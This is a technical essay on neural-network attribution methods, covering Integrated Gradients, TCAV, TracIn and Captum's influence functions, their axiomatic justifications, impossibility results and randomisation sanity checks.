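The Arnoldi method relies on the fact that a computer can multiply the Hessian by a vector without ever writing out the Hessian. It starts with one vector and multiplies repeatedly, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After about 200 rounds, the vectors usually cover the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. The method then solves a small problem within these 200 directions and keeps about 50 of them, with their curvatures. Let the columns of L be the directions and let V be the diagonal matrix of their curvatures. The approximation is

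H⁻¹ ≈ L V⁻¹ Lᵀ = R Rᵀ, with R = L V^(−1/2)

The release notes give L V⁻¹ Lᵀ as the formula for R, which can't be right, because R should have only 50 columns. Multiplying an example's gradient by Rᵀ leaves 50 numbers, and the influence score is the dot product of two such lists. After the initial work, each new example needs only one gradient and one multiplication. But R takes up 20 gigabytes for a model with 100 million parameters.

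Both of Captum's classes keep only the directions of highest curvature, so even the naive version isn't exact, although the release notes call it exact and recommend it as a reference. This could matter a good deal, because the smallest curvatures produce the largest entries of the inverse. If the curvatures in two directions are 10 and 0.1, the inverse has values of 0.1 and 10. Keeping only the first direction replaces the 10 with zero, which discards the direction in which retraining would move the parameters furthest. The developers drop low-curvature directions because estimates of very small curvatures are unreliable, and dividing by them can produce huge, meaningless scores.

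The loss has no curvature in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, name this as a main difficulty with influence functions for deep networks. They avoid the inverse by randomly sampling parameters around the trained ones and using statistics of the loss at those points.

It is less clear whether a user who installs Captum today gets the two classes. They arrived in version 0.8.0, and adebayoj, in *Influence Embeddings*, a code repository for a related method, also reports that Captum includes the Arnoldi version. PyPI's list of algorithms for the current version, 0.9.0, names the TracIn classes and leaves out both influence functions. This is weak evidence that the developers removed them, since the same list leaves out TCAV. The example in the release notes also imports the naive class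 from one of Captum's internal modules and not from `captum.influence`, which could explain why the classes are hard to find. The quickest check is to try the import:

```python
from captum.influence._core.influence_function import (
    ArnoldiInfluenceFunction, NaiveInfluenceFunction)
```

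## What can be proved about the three scores

Integrated Gradients and TracIn rest on the same piece of calculus. When a point moves along a path, a function of that point changes by the sum, over all the tiny steps, of the gradient times the step. If each step is itself a sum of several movements, the total change divides into one share for each movement:

share of one movement = sum over the path of (gradient · that movement's part of the step)

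Integrated Gradients moves an image from the baseline to the photograph and divides the change in the zebra logit among the pixels, according to each pixel's part in each step. TracIn follows the network's parameters during training and divides the change in test loss among the training examples in each batch, according to each example's part in the step, with a decrease in loss counted as positive. The shares add up to the total change exactly in Integrated Gradients but only approximately in TracIn.

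The shares would also add up if we divided the steps differently, so a correct total can't show that the division or the path is a good one. Users of Integrated Gradients choose the path by choosing a baseline and a straight line. TracIn follows the path that training took, so its users have less to choose.

TCAV takes a derivative at one activation in one direction, not along a path, so its scores have no total to add up to. One could create a total by choosing enough concept directions to describe every possible change in the activations, but in the GoogLeNet layer `inception4c` that would take 100,352 concepts. The provable results about TCAV concern whether the CAV points in the concept's direction and how much it varies with the example pictures.

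### Which axioms single out Integrated Gradients

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the rule that irrelevant features score zero. They also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Neither claim holds as stated, but later work has repaired both.

The first claim relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing costs, for instance among towns that build a reservoir together. In that setting, costs never fall when a town asks for more water, and no town pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall when an input increases, and its attributions can be negative. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that, for these reasons, the theorem doesn't carry over to networks.

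Their counterexample uses the function x₁ × x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The output is 0 at both points. The path raises x₂ to 1, raises x₁ to 1, and then lowers x₂ back to 0. The output rises by 1 while x₁ changes and falls by 1 while x₂ returns to 0, so the scores are (1, −1). These scores satisfy all four axioms, but x₂ gets a score of −1 even though it has the same value in the baseline and the input. Friedman's theorem covers only one-way paths, on which no feature reverses direction. In this example, every such path gives both features a score of 0.

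The detour also shows a smaller error. When a single feature changes, completeness guarantees it a non-zero score only if the unchanged features score zero. They do in Integrated Gradients, but not in every method that satisfies completeness.

Lundstrom and colleagues fix the first claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may receive a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom, completeness, linearity and the zero rule are exactly the averages over one-way paths. A version for ReLU networks needs a further technical condition. It is still not known whether the original four axioms also allow methods that aren't averages over paths of any kind.

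Even the repaired theorem allows a large family of methods, including both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. These two gave different attributions earlier for min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Splitting the Shapley value into its two paths, each changing one feature at a time, shows why the attributions differ.

| Path | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (Integrated Gradients) | 1 | 0 |
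| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two one-at-a-time paths (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the features change one at a time, nothing happens until the second one moves, and that feature takes all the credit.

Symmetry, the axiom meant to settle the choice among single paths, applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas with noticing that a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a different path in all others. With two features, it could follow the straight line when they match and otherwise raise x₁ before x₂. That rule gives (0, 1) for the input (1, 3) and satisfies every axiom in the 2017 paper.

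*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* closes this gap by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Measuring x₂ in units three times as large turns the input (1, 3) into (1, 1). Because the two features are now equal, the rule takes the straight line, and its scores change from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which violates the axiom. Among single one-way paths, only the straight line satisfies both symmetry and scale invariance.

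This property is useful for image classifiers, which often rescale each colour channel before the first layer. Computing the scores before or after the rescaling gives the same result, as long as the baseline is rescaled too.

The Shapley value also satisfies both axioms, and the theorem excludes it only because it averages over many paths instead of using one. Other sets of axioms exclude it more directly. One such axiom, proportionality, requires that when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's score is proportional to its value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), the output is 64. Integrated Gradients divides it proportionally into 16 and 48, while the Shapley value gives 19 and 45. Proportionality is easier to justify for two investors who put one and three dollars into the same fund than for two pixels, and the paper acknowledges that it fits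 cost-sharing better than attribution.

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of path from the division of credit along it. They prove that once the path is fixed, the integral used in path methods is the only rule that satisfies their axioms. The proof relies heavily on one axiom, which says that a feature's score may depend on the model only through that feature's own contributions at each point along the path. This axiom comes close to assuming the result, but the result still suggests that anyone who dislikes the scores should look at the path before changing the formula.

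They propose choosing the path by optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move a whole set of reference points, such as random noise, onto the distribution of real images. In the ideal case, each point travels in a straight line, and the result is ordinary Integrated Gradients with a baseline matched to each image, so the method still depends on the choice of baseline.

Integrated Gradients scores can jump when the input changes slightly, and no uniqueness theorem rules this out. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, x₁ gets all the credit at (1, 1.01), and x₂ gets all of it at (1.01, 1). At (1, 1), the scores are undefined because the straight path runs along the kink, where the gradient doesn't exist. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can produce jumps like this, and that limiting how fast the gradient changes also limits how fast the scores change.

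### Why a complete score can miss the effect of a change

A positive score from Integrated Gradients does not guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the output, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail for every method that is both complete and linear. These methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values.

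Four functions of one feature are enough to see why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Function | Score | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Output rises |
| 2x up to 0.75, then 3 − 2x | 1 | Output falls |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | None |
| \|x − 0.5\| | 0 | Output rises |

If a model has a single feature, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The scores are also fixed in a model with many features if its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Linearity makes each feature's score depend only on its own function, and completeness then requires the score to equal that function's value at 1 minus its value at 0. Any method that gives different scores for these models violates one of the axioms.

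The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary in an interval around its actual value, and the baseline must be able to fall outside that interval. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in either of two specified ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption. Between the baseline and the interval, the output of such a network can rise or fall by whatever amount produces a given score.

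To define "no better than random guessing", suppose a user looks only at the score and decides whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Specificity is the chance of choosing "raises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the chance of choosing "lowers" when that is true, each calculated for the least favourable model in the class. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "lowers" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two add up to 1 for every strategy that ignores the score, and the theorem proves that no strategy based on the score can guarantee a higher sum.

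This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that Integrated Gradients is wrong half the time on networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for functions such as ax² − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. They conclude that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these functions.

The result as stated seems to omit a condition on the baseline. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs differ for about 31% of the functions. If it is always 0.8, they differ for only about 2%, because the function has less room to change direction between the input and a nearby baseline. Both baselines meet the stated requirement.

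Experiments with trained networks gave the theorem some support. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests are weak evidence about whole regions, such as a zebra's flank, because they changed one pixel at a time, and few people read an attribution map pixel by pixel.

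Despite the theorem, a user can still answer the question in several ways. Every method in the comparison gives the right answer for a linear model. The ordinary gradient is enough for a tiny change to a feature, and for a larger change the user can edit the feature and run the model again. For example, a loan applicant can't conclude from a positive score for income that a higher income would help, but the bank can check by running the model with a higher income.

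Repeated runs also come with a guarantee if the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that with about 20,000 runs, a user could detect a model's reliance on a ten-pixel watermark with more than 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is practical only when the user already suspects a few features.

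*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the network, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If every training zebra has stripes and stands in dry grass, two equally accurate networks might rely on different cues. A ranking that is faithful to both networks then has to change between them, and one that stays the same must misdescribe a network or leave the cues unranked. This is a reason not to treat one network's Integrated Gradients scores as facts about zebras, but it is no objection to using them to describe that network.

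### Classifier weights and the direction of a concept

A CAV is supposed to point in the direction in which a concept moves the activations, but the weights of a good classifier may point in a different direction.

Suppose a layer has two units and its activation is

s(1, 0) + d(1, 1)

where s is 1 if the picture has stripes and 0 if it doesn't, and d is its brightness, which varies independently of the stripes. The first unit holds s + d and the second holds d. To detect stripes, a classifier subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). It never makes a mistake.

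Now let the zebra logit equal the second unit, so that its gradient is (0, 1). The gradient's dot product with the classifier's weights is −1 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 0. Adding stripes changes only the first unit and doesn't affect the logit, but a user would conclude from the score that stripes consistently count against "zebra".

The error comes from the −1 in the weights, which is there to cancel the brightness. A step of (1, −1) is the same as adding two units of stripes and removing one unit of brightness:

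(1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1)

The logit falls because the picture gets darker. The usual checks don't reveal this, since the classifier is perfectly accurate on new pictures and its weights barely change with a different random set. The result would also pass the significance test easily.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, take a remedy from brain imaging, where researchers distinguish the filter that detects a signal from the pattern that the signal produces. Their pattern-based CAV is the covariance between the activations and the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. For a label that is simply yes or no, this equals

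average activation with the concept − average activation without it

In the example, brightness averages out and the difference is (1, 0). Its dot product with the gradient is 0, which is correct.

For linear discriminant analysis, a common linear classifier, the weights are Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two groups and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. The pattern is μ₁ − μ₀. The weights and the pattern point the same way if the variation unrelated to the concept is equally large in every direction, which is unlikely in a real layer. The formula also helps explain why Ramaswamy and colleagues found nearly perpendicular CAVs for the same concept in two photo collections. The unrelated variation differs between the collections, so the classifiers have to cancel different variation.

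The scale of the activations also affects the CAV. If the unit that responds to stripes has values a thousand times larger than the others, a classifier needs only a small weight there, so the stripes almost vanish from the CAV but remain in the pattern. Rescaling the activations first reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people commonly skip that step.

To compare the two kinds of CAV in real networks, they planted concepts whose directions they could measure. They stamped the time on 1% of the melanoma photographs in a skin-cancer dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated pictures of birds whose class depended on a single body part. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were. As expected, the classifier was better at separating the pictures.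 The comparison favours the pattern somewhat, because the true direction also came from pairs of pictures with and without the concept.

When the data are not controlled in this way, the difference of averages also includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets. If the striped pictures in the two-unit example are also brighter by 0.5, the pattern becomes (1.5, 0.5), and TCAV gives a sensitivity of 0.5 for a concept that still has no effect. The classifier's weights are still (1, −1), which is also wrong. With pattern-based CAVs, it therefore matters more that the random pictures resemble the concept pictures in every other respect. To use a pattern-based CAV in Captum, a user could supply a custom classifier that returns the difference of averages as its weights.

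### How much a CAV varies

Users can reduce the variation in a CAV by adding random examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) sums the variances of a CAV's entries over repeated runs and finds that the total falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples in each run. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many random examples. The difference of averages followed the 1/N rule most closely. For concepts made of positive, negative and neutral adjectives, the fitted variances were 2.42/N in one layer of a text model and 3.27/N in another.

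*α-TCAV* (2026) points out that a more stable CAV needn't give a more stable TCAV score. In the two-unit example, the average brightness of the two sets will differ by a small amount e in a finite sample, so the difference of averages is (1 + e, e) and the concept sensitivity is e. If every zebra photograph has the same gradient, the TCAV score is 1 when e is positive and 0 when it is negative. Collecting more pictures brings e closer to zero, but its sign is still random, so the score can still be either 0 or 1.

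If every run used new concept pictures and new random pictures, those scores would average 0.5, and the t-test would usually give the right answer. But Kim and colleagues change only the random pictures. If the concept pictures happen to be slightly brighter than average, e will be positive in most runs, and this accident can look significant after 500 runs. A user can detect the problem by checking the mean sensitivity, which would be close to zero, or by dividing the concept pictures into several groups and repeating the calculation with each.

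The 1/N rule applies only to random variation. In the two-unit example, more pictures bring the classifier closer to (1, −1), the wrong direction.

### Two copies of one training example

An example's credit can differ greatly from the effect of removing it, as with the two near-identical zebra photographs in the first section. For a very small model, we can calculate the difference exactly.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0 and is the model's prediction for every input. The training set holds two copies of an example with the value 1, and the test example also has the value 1. The loss is half the squared error, so the test loss starts at 0.5. In each epoch, the model trains on copy A and then copy B with a learning rate of 0.1, so each step removes a tenth of the remaining error. The credits below are the actual decreases in test loss during each copy's steps, so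 they contain no approximation error.

| | 10 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Credit of copy A | 0.272 | 0.276 |
| Credit of copy B | 0.220 | 0.224 |
| Rise in final test loss without one copy | 0.053 | 0.00001 |
| Rise in final test loss without both | 0.493 | 0.500 |

Longer training hardly changes the credits, but it almost eliminates the effect of removing one copy, because the model has time to learn the same thing from the other. Copy A gets more credit than copy B only because it comes first in each epoch.

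The credits sum to the effect of removing both copies, but only because the two copies are the whole training set and the model's parameters never change without them. In a larger dataset, the credits of a group needn't sum to the effect of removing it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that related examples often have a combined effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. Removing any single zebra photograph might make no difference, even though the network could not recognise zebras if all of them were removed.

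Integrated Gradients divides credit between redundant features. For the function min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), each feature scores 0.5, even though setting either one alone back to 0 leaves the output at 1.

### The effect of early steps on later ones

TracIn misses the redundancy because it measures each step's effect on the test loss immediately and then ignores what happens to that effect. Suppose a training run skips example z at step t. The parameters then differ from those of the original run by

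δₜ₊₁ = ηₜ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

At the next step, the two runs have different parameters and so compute different gradients. To a first approximation, the gap changes at each later step s according to

δₛ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₛHₛ)δₛ

where I is the identity matrix and Hₛ is the Hessian of that step's training loss. The effect on the final test loss is approximately the dot product of the final gap with the final test gradient. TracIn leaves out all the later factors and uses the test gradient at step t.

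In the one-parameter model, the Hessian is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, so each later step shrinks the gap by a tenth. After 50 more steps, only 0.5% of it is left. The step lowered the test loss when it happened, but later steps would have made up for its absence.

Unrolled methods keep these factors. They treat the whole training run as one calculation and differentiate the final test loss with respect to the weight of each training example. For the ten-epoch run in the table, the unrolled estimate of the effect of removing one copy is 0.016. This is much closer to the actual effect of 0.053 than either credit is, but it is still too low because removing an example is a large change in its weight. The calculation requires the parameters and curvature at every step, so it has to be approximated for a large network.

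Influence functions appear as a special case. If the model has reached an optimum and training continues with a constant Hessian and learning rate, each visit to an example gives the same push, and the later steps shrink the earlier pushes. The factors then form a geometric series:

η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …] = H⁻¹

The series converges to the inverse Hessian in the influence function only if the loss curves upwards in every direction and the learning rate is small enough.

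Later steps can also magnify the effect of an early one. Suppose the training loss has two equally deep minima, at θ = −1 and θ = 1, with a maximum between them at 0, and that the model starts at −0.005. One example is used only in the first step, which moves θ to 0.005. The remaining examples then move it to 1. If the test loss is half the squared distance from 1, the first step lowers the loss by only about 0.01, and TracIn gives the other examples nearly all the credit. Without that step, the model would have ended at −1 with a test loss of 2.

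An unrolled estimate would miss this effect too. A slightly weaker push would still move θ into the right-hand valley, where it ends at 1, so the derivative of the final loss is close to zero. Finding the effect would require retraining the model without the example.

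## Tests that randomise the model, the training run or the examples

The proofs cover whole classes of networks, so they can't show whether the scores for a particular network reflect what it learned. Randomisation tests can partly check this with little effort. The user randomises the model, the training run or the examples, recomputes the scores and measures how much they change.

Whether scores should change depends on what the user randomised. Scores that describe a network should change when the network loses what it has learned. If a pixel map looks the same after someone replaces the trained weights with random numbers, it can't help anyone find out what went wrong in training. But scores should stay much the same when only an irrelevant random choice changes, such as which random pictures a TCAV user drew. A method can easily meet one of these requirements and fail the other, for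 example by producing a map that never changes, even when the weights do, or a map of fresh noise that changes every time.

### Integrated Gradients on a network with random weights

The best-known tests come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). In their weight test, they replace a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output layer, until the whole network is random. After randomising each layer, they compare the new saliency map with the original.

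The label test trains a new network on shuffled training labels until it fits more than 95% of the examples. That network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new pictures, so its maps shouldn't look like those of a network that learned the real labels.

They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. They also used smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They compared the maps in several ways:

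- Spearman's rank correlation puts the pixels of each map in order of score and compares the two orders. It is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. They calculated it both with signed scores and with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the average, the spread and the pattern of scores in small patches.
- Histograms of oriented gradients show whether the two maps have edges running in the same directions.

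The plain gradient changed a lot in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, hardly changed in the weight test, even when every weight was random.

Integrated Gradients had mixed results. In its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation. The unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and edge histograms all showed that the map still resembled the original, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the label test, many attributions changed sign but the digit still stood out, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

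### Why the outline survives

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. That difference depends only on the photograph and the baseline, so randomising the network's weights doesn't affect it. An example with four pixels and a black baseline shows this.

| Brightness | Average gradient, trained network | Score | Average gradient, random network | Score |
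|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 |

If we ignore the signs, both maps show the same picture, with two dark pixels, a medium one and a bright one, so their rank correlation is 1. Other random gradients could swap the medium and bright pixels, but as long as neither gradient is zero, the unsigned correlation can't fall below 0.78. The signed correlation here is −1. A random network with the opposite gradients would give 1, so the signed correlation averages zero over many random networks.

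Convolutional networks can also produce outlines without the multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are switched on. The same units are on throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges, where the pattern of active units changes. This happens even if the filter is random, so the outline can come from the architecture.

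Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the people who introduced Integrated Gradients, objected to how the tests measured similarity. Their paper, *A Note about*, replied to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, an earlier version of the same work that reported high correlations on MNIST. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black, and with a black baseline they score zero for every network. Two maps that share zeros in half of their pixels and are otherwise random have an unsigned correlation above 0.8. If they share zeros in 80% of their pixels, the correlation is about 0.98.

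Sundararajan and Taly repeated the weight test on 50 digits, leaving out the black pixels. The unsigned correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomised, and stayed there. For comparison, they multiplied the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers and correlated the results, which gave an average of 0.424. The remaining similarity was therefore about what one would expect if the maps still reflected the input image but nothing about the network. With signed scores, the correlation fell to zero.

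This also matters for the 2018 paper's ImageNet results. Adebayo and colleagues checked their measures by comparing Integrated Gradients maps with pure noise, and every measure averaged less than 0.005. But a random network's Integrated Gradients map is noise multiplied by the photograph, so a value well above zero doesn't necessarily mean that the method ignores the weights.

The two groups agree on most of the facts. Integrated Gradients scores depend on the weights, mainly through their signs, and a picture of their absolute values can hide this. Sundararajan and Taly add that a randomised network's scores sum to nearly zero, because its logit hardly changes between the baseline and the digit, and that rescaling each map to full brightness hides this too. They accept that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and they don't claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy. Users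 often draw unsigned maps, the version that randomisation changes least.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Captum's developers Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the weight test on an Inception network with and without the multiplication, which Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` setting controls. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third stage onwards and the SSIM was about half as high.

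They also tested BERT, a language model, after training it to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Both versions changed so much that their median similarity to the original scores was close to zero. Word embeddings have no outline to preserve, and adding up each token's scores lets positive and negative values cancel. The image results come mostly from single pictures, with a check on ten. Still, comparing the two versions, as they advise, takes little work, and an outline that appears only with the multiplication probably comes from the photograph.

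### Disputes over the task and the measure

A trained network and a random one could produce similar maps that are both correct. If the digit is the only thing in the picture, any network that responds to the picture will respond to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, they deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label.

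Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the maps highlighted the right object. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the earlier failure may have come from the task. They didn't test Integrated Gradients, and they relied on example maps rather than similarity scores. Their result disproves the claim that guided backpropagation's maps are independent of the network, but it doesn't show that the maps are informative for ordinary photographs, where a user still couldn't tell a trained network from a random one from them.

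A different objection is that noise does too well. One factor in the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in matching patches of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method adds unrelated noise to every map, the variances grow but the covariance, on average, does not. The similarity therefore falls, which looks like greater sensitivity to the weights. For maps that consist only of noise, the average covariance is zero and the similarity almost vanishes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that this favours gradient methods, whose maps are noisy in deep networks. Integrated Gradients benefits less than the plain gradient because averaging along the path removes some of the noise.

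They also show that randomising from the top destroys less than it seems to. The lower layers still work, so if they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the random layers above them can't make it affect the output. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose that two equally large groups of units feed into a random layer, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's contribution to a unit is positive, the weak group's contribution has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

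Skip connections in a ResNet carry activations around each block of layers. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated with their old values, so a faithful attribution map shouldn't have changed much either. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomises from the bottom layer up. With less noise, gradient methods looked less sensitive to randomisation, as Binder and colleagues would predict. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains only a small part of the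 differences.

Their other repair avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures

(entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network

A method that returns the same kind of noise for both networks scores about zero, which fixes the main fault of SSIM. But the test adds the assumption that a random network should have a more complex explanation than a trained one. A histogram also ignores where the scores are, so the high scores could move from the zebra to the grass without changing the entropy.

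Recent results still depend on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests explanations of a vision transformer on medical images. After full randomisation, Integrated Gradients changed more than the other methods, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 to the original map. The network's built-in map seemed almost unaffected, with a similarity of 0.963, but only 10.9% of its highest-scoring patches were the same as before, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. For example, (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1) rank their entries in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.995.

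Studies also differ in what they randomise. Adebayo and colleagues reset all of Inception's trainable values, including those of its normalisation layers. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the "fully randomised" ResNet-50 keeps its trained normalisation values, and the vision transformer keeps several other trained parts. Some of the similarity that remains could come from these trained parts, so results from the two set-ups aren't directly comparable.

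### TCAV with different pictures

TCAV scores can vary by chance with the choice of random pictures, concept pictures and class photographs, and with the training of the classifier. In Captum's zebra tutorial, changing the random set moved the sign count for stripes by at most 0.02, but the scores were near 1 and so had little room to vary.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* reports that using more random pictures reduces the variance of the TCAV score only up to a point. The variance of the CAV itself falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. With striped, zigzagged and dotted pictures from ImageNet, the variance of the TCAV score also fell at first, but in many settings it then levelled off. The paper suggests this happens because some class photographs have a concept sensitivity close to zero, so a tiny change in the CAV changes its sign, and the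 TCAV score counts only signs.

Suppose that 10 of 50 zebra photographs are borderline in this way, and each is positive in half of the runs. If their signs change independently, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the photographs have similar gradients and all change sign together, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the score switches between two values 0.2 apart. In theory, more pictures should eventually settle the sign of any sensitivity that isn't exactly zero in the limit, but a user may not have that many. It is easier to count the sensitivities near zero and report that number with the score.

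The choice of class photographs also adds error. If a score of 0.7 comes from 50 zebra photographs, its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 0.065, even with a perfectly stable CAV. Another 50 photographs could easily give 0.6 or 0.8.

None of this measures the effect of the concept pictures, which can be large, as the nearly perpendicular CAVs from two photo collections showed. A user can partly estimate this effect by training CAVs on random subsets of 20, 50 and 100 striped pictures and comparing the scores. Retraining the classifier on the same pictures shows how much of the variation comes from the classifier alone. Small, deliberate alterations to the example pictures can also change TCAV scores, even when the scores are stable under random changes.

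The weight test also works for TCAV, but it needs many random networks. Random layers still respond differently to stripes and dots, so the concept classifier may find a usable CAV. The gradients above that layer are arbitrary but often similar for all zebra photographs, so the score may be close to 0 or 1. At the last hidden layer of most classification networks, it must be exactly 0 or 1. A score of 1 from one random network therefore doesn't mean that TCAV has failed the test. Over many randomisations, the scores should spread out on both sides of 0.5, and the trained network's score should be more consistent.

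### TracIn across training runs

TracIn follows a single training run, and every run depends on random starting parameters, example order and batches. The experiments in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) change one of these at a time. To study the starting parameters, for instance, the researchers used different random seeds but kept everything else, including the data order, fixed. For each of 200 test examples, they scored every training example in every run, then averaged the correlations between the scores from each pair of runs.

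All the methods tested were extremely sensitive to the starting parameters, especially leave-one-out retraining and influence functions. The scores were also very sensitive to data order and batch size.

Leave-one-out retraining involves no approximation, so its instability can't come from a bad formula. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, that the random starting parameters and the make-up of the batches change the true effect of an example, not just the estimate. In the two-valley model from the previous section, leaving out one early step raises the final test loss from 0 to 2. If the model starts from 0.3 instead, it reaches the right-hand valley with or without that step, so the true effect in that run is zero.

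Whether variation between seeds counts as error depends on what the user wants to know. A user investigating why a deployed network classified a zebra as a horse needs the influences in the run that produced that network, even if another run would have differed. But a list from one run is weak evidence for deciding which photographs to remove from a dataset before retraining, because that decision requires examples that matter in most runs.

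If a user recomputes TracIn on the same training run with different checkpoints, different layers or a new random projection, any variation in the results is clearly error, because the true influences haven't changed. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the checkpoints and layers takes human judgement. Comparing the lists from two reasonable choices shows how much the results depend on that judgement.

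The checkpoint formula removes one chance effect of the run, the order of the examples. As Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, it gives identical training examples the same score, which the idealised version almost never does, and this brings it closer to an average over possible runs. But it still uses the checkpoints of one run, so it can't average over starting parameters.

Measuring the real effect of removing a training example by averaging over runs is often impractical. Suppose the loss on a test photograph varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one training photograph raises the average loss by 0.001. To make that difference twice its standard error, a researcher would need 20,000 runs with the training photograph and 20,000 without it.

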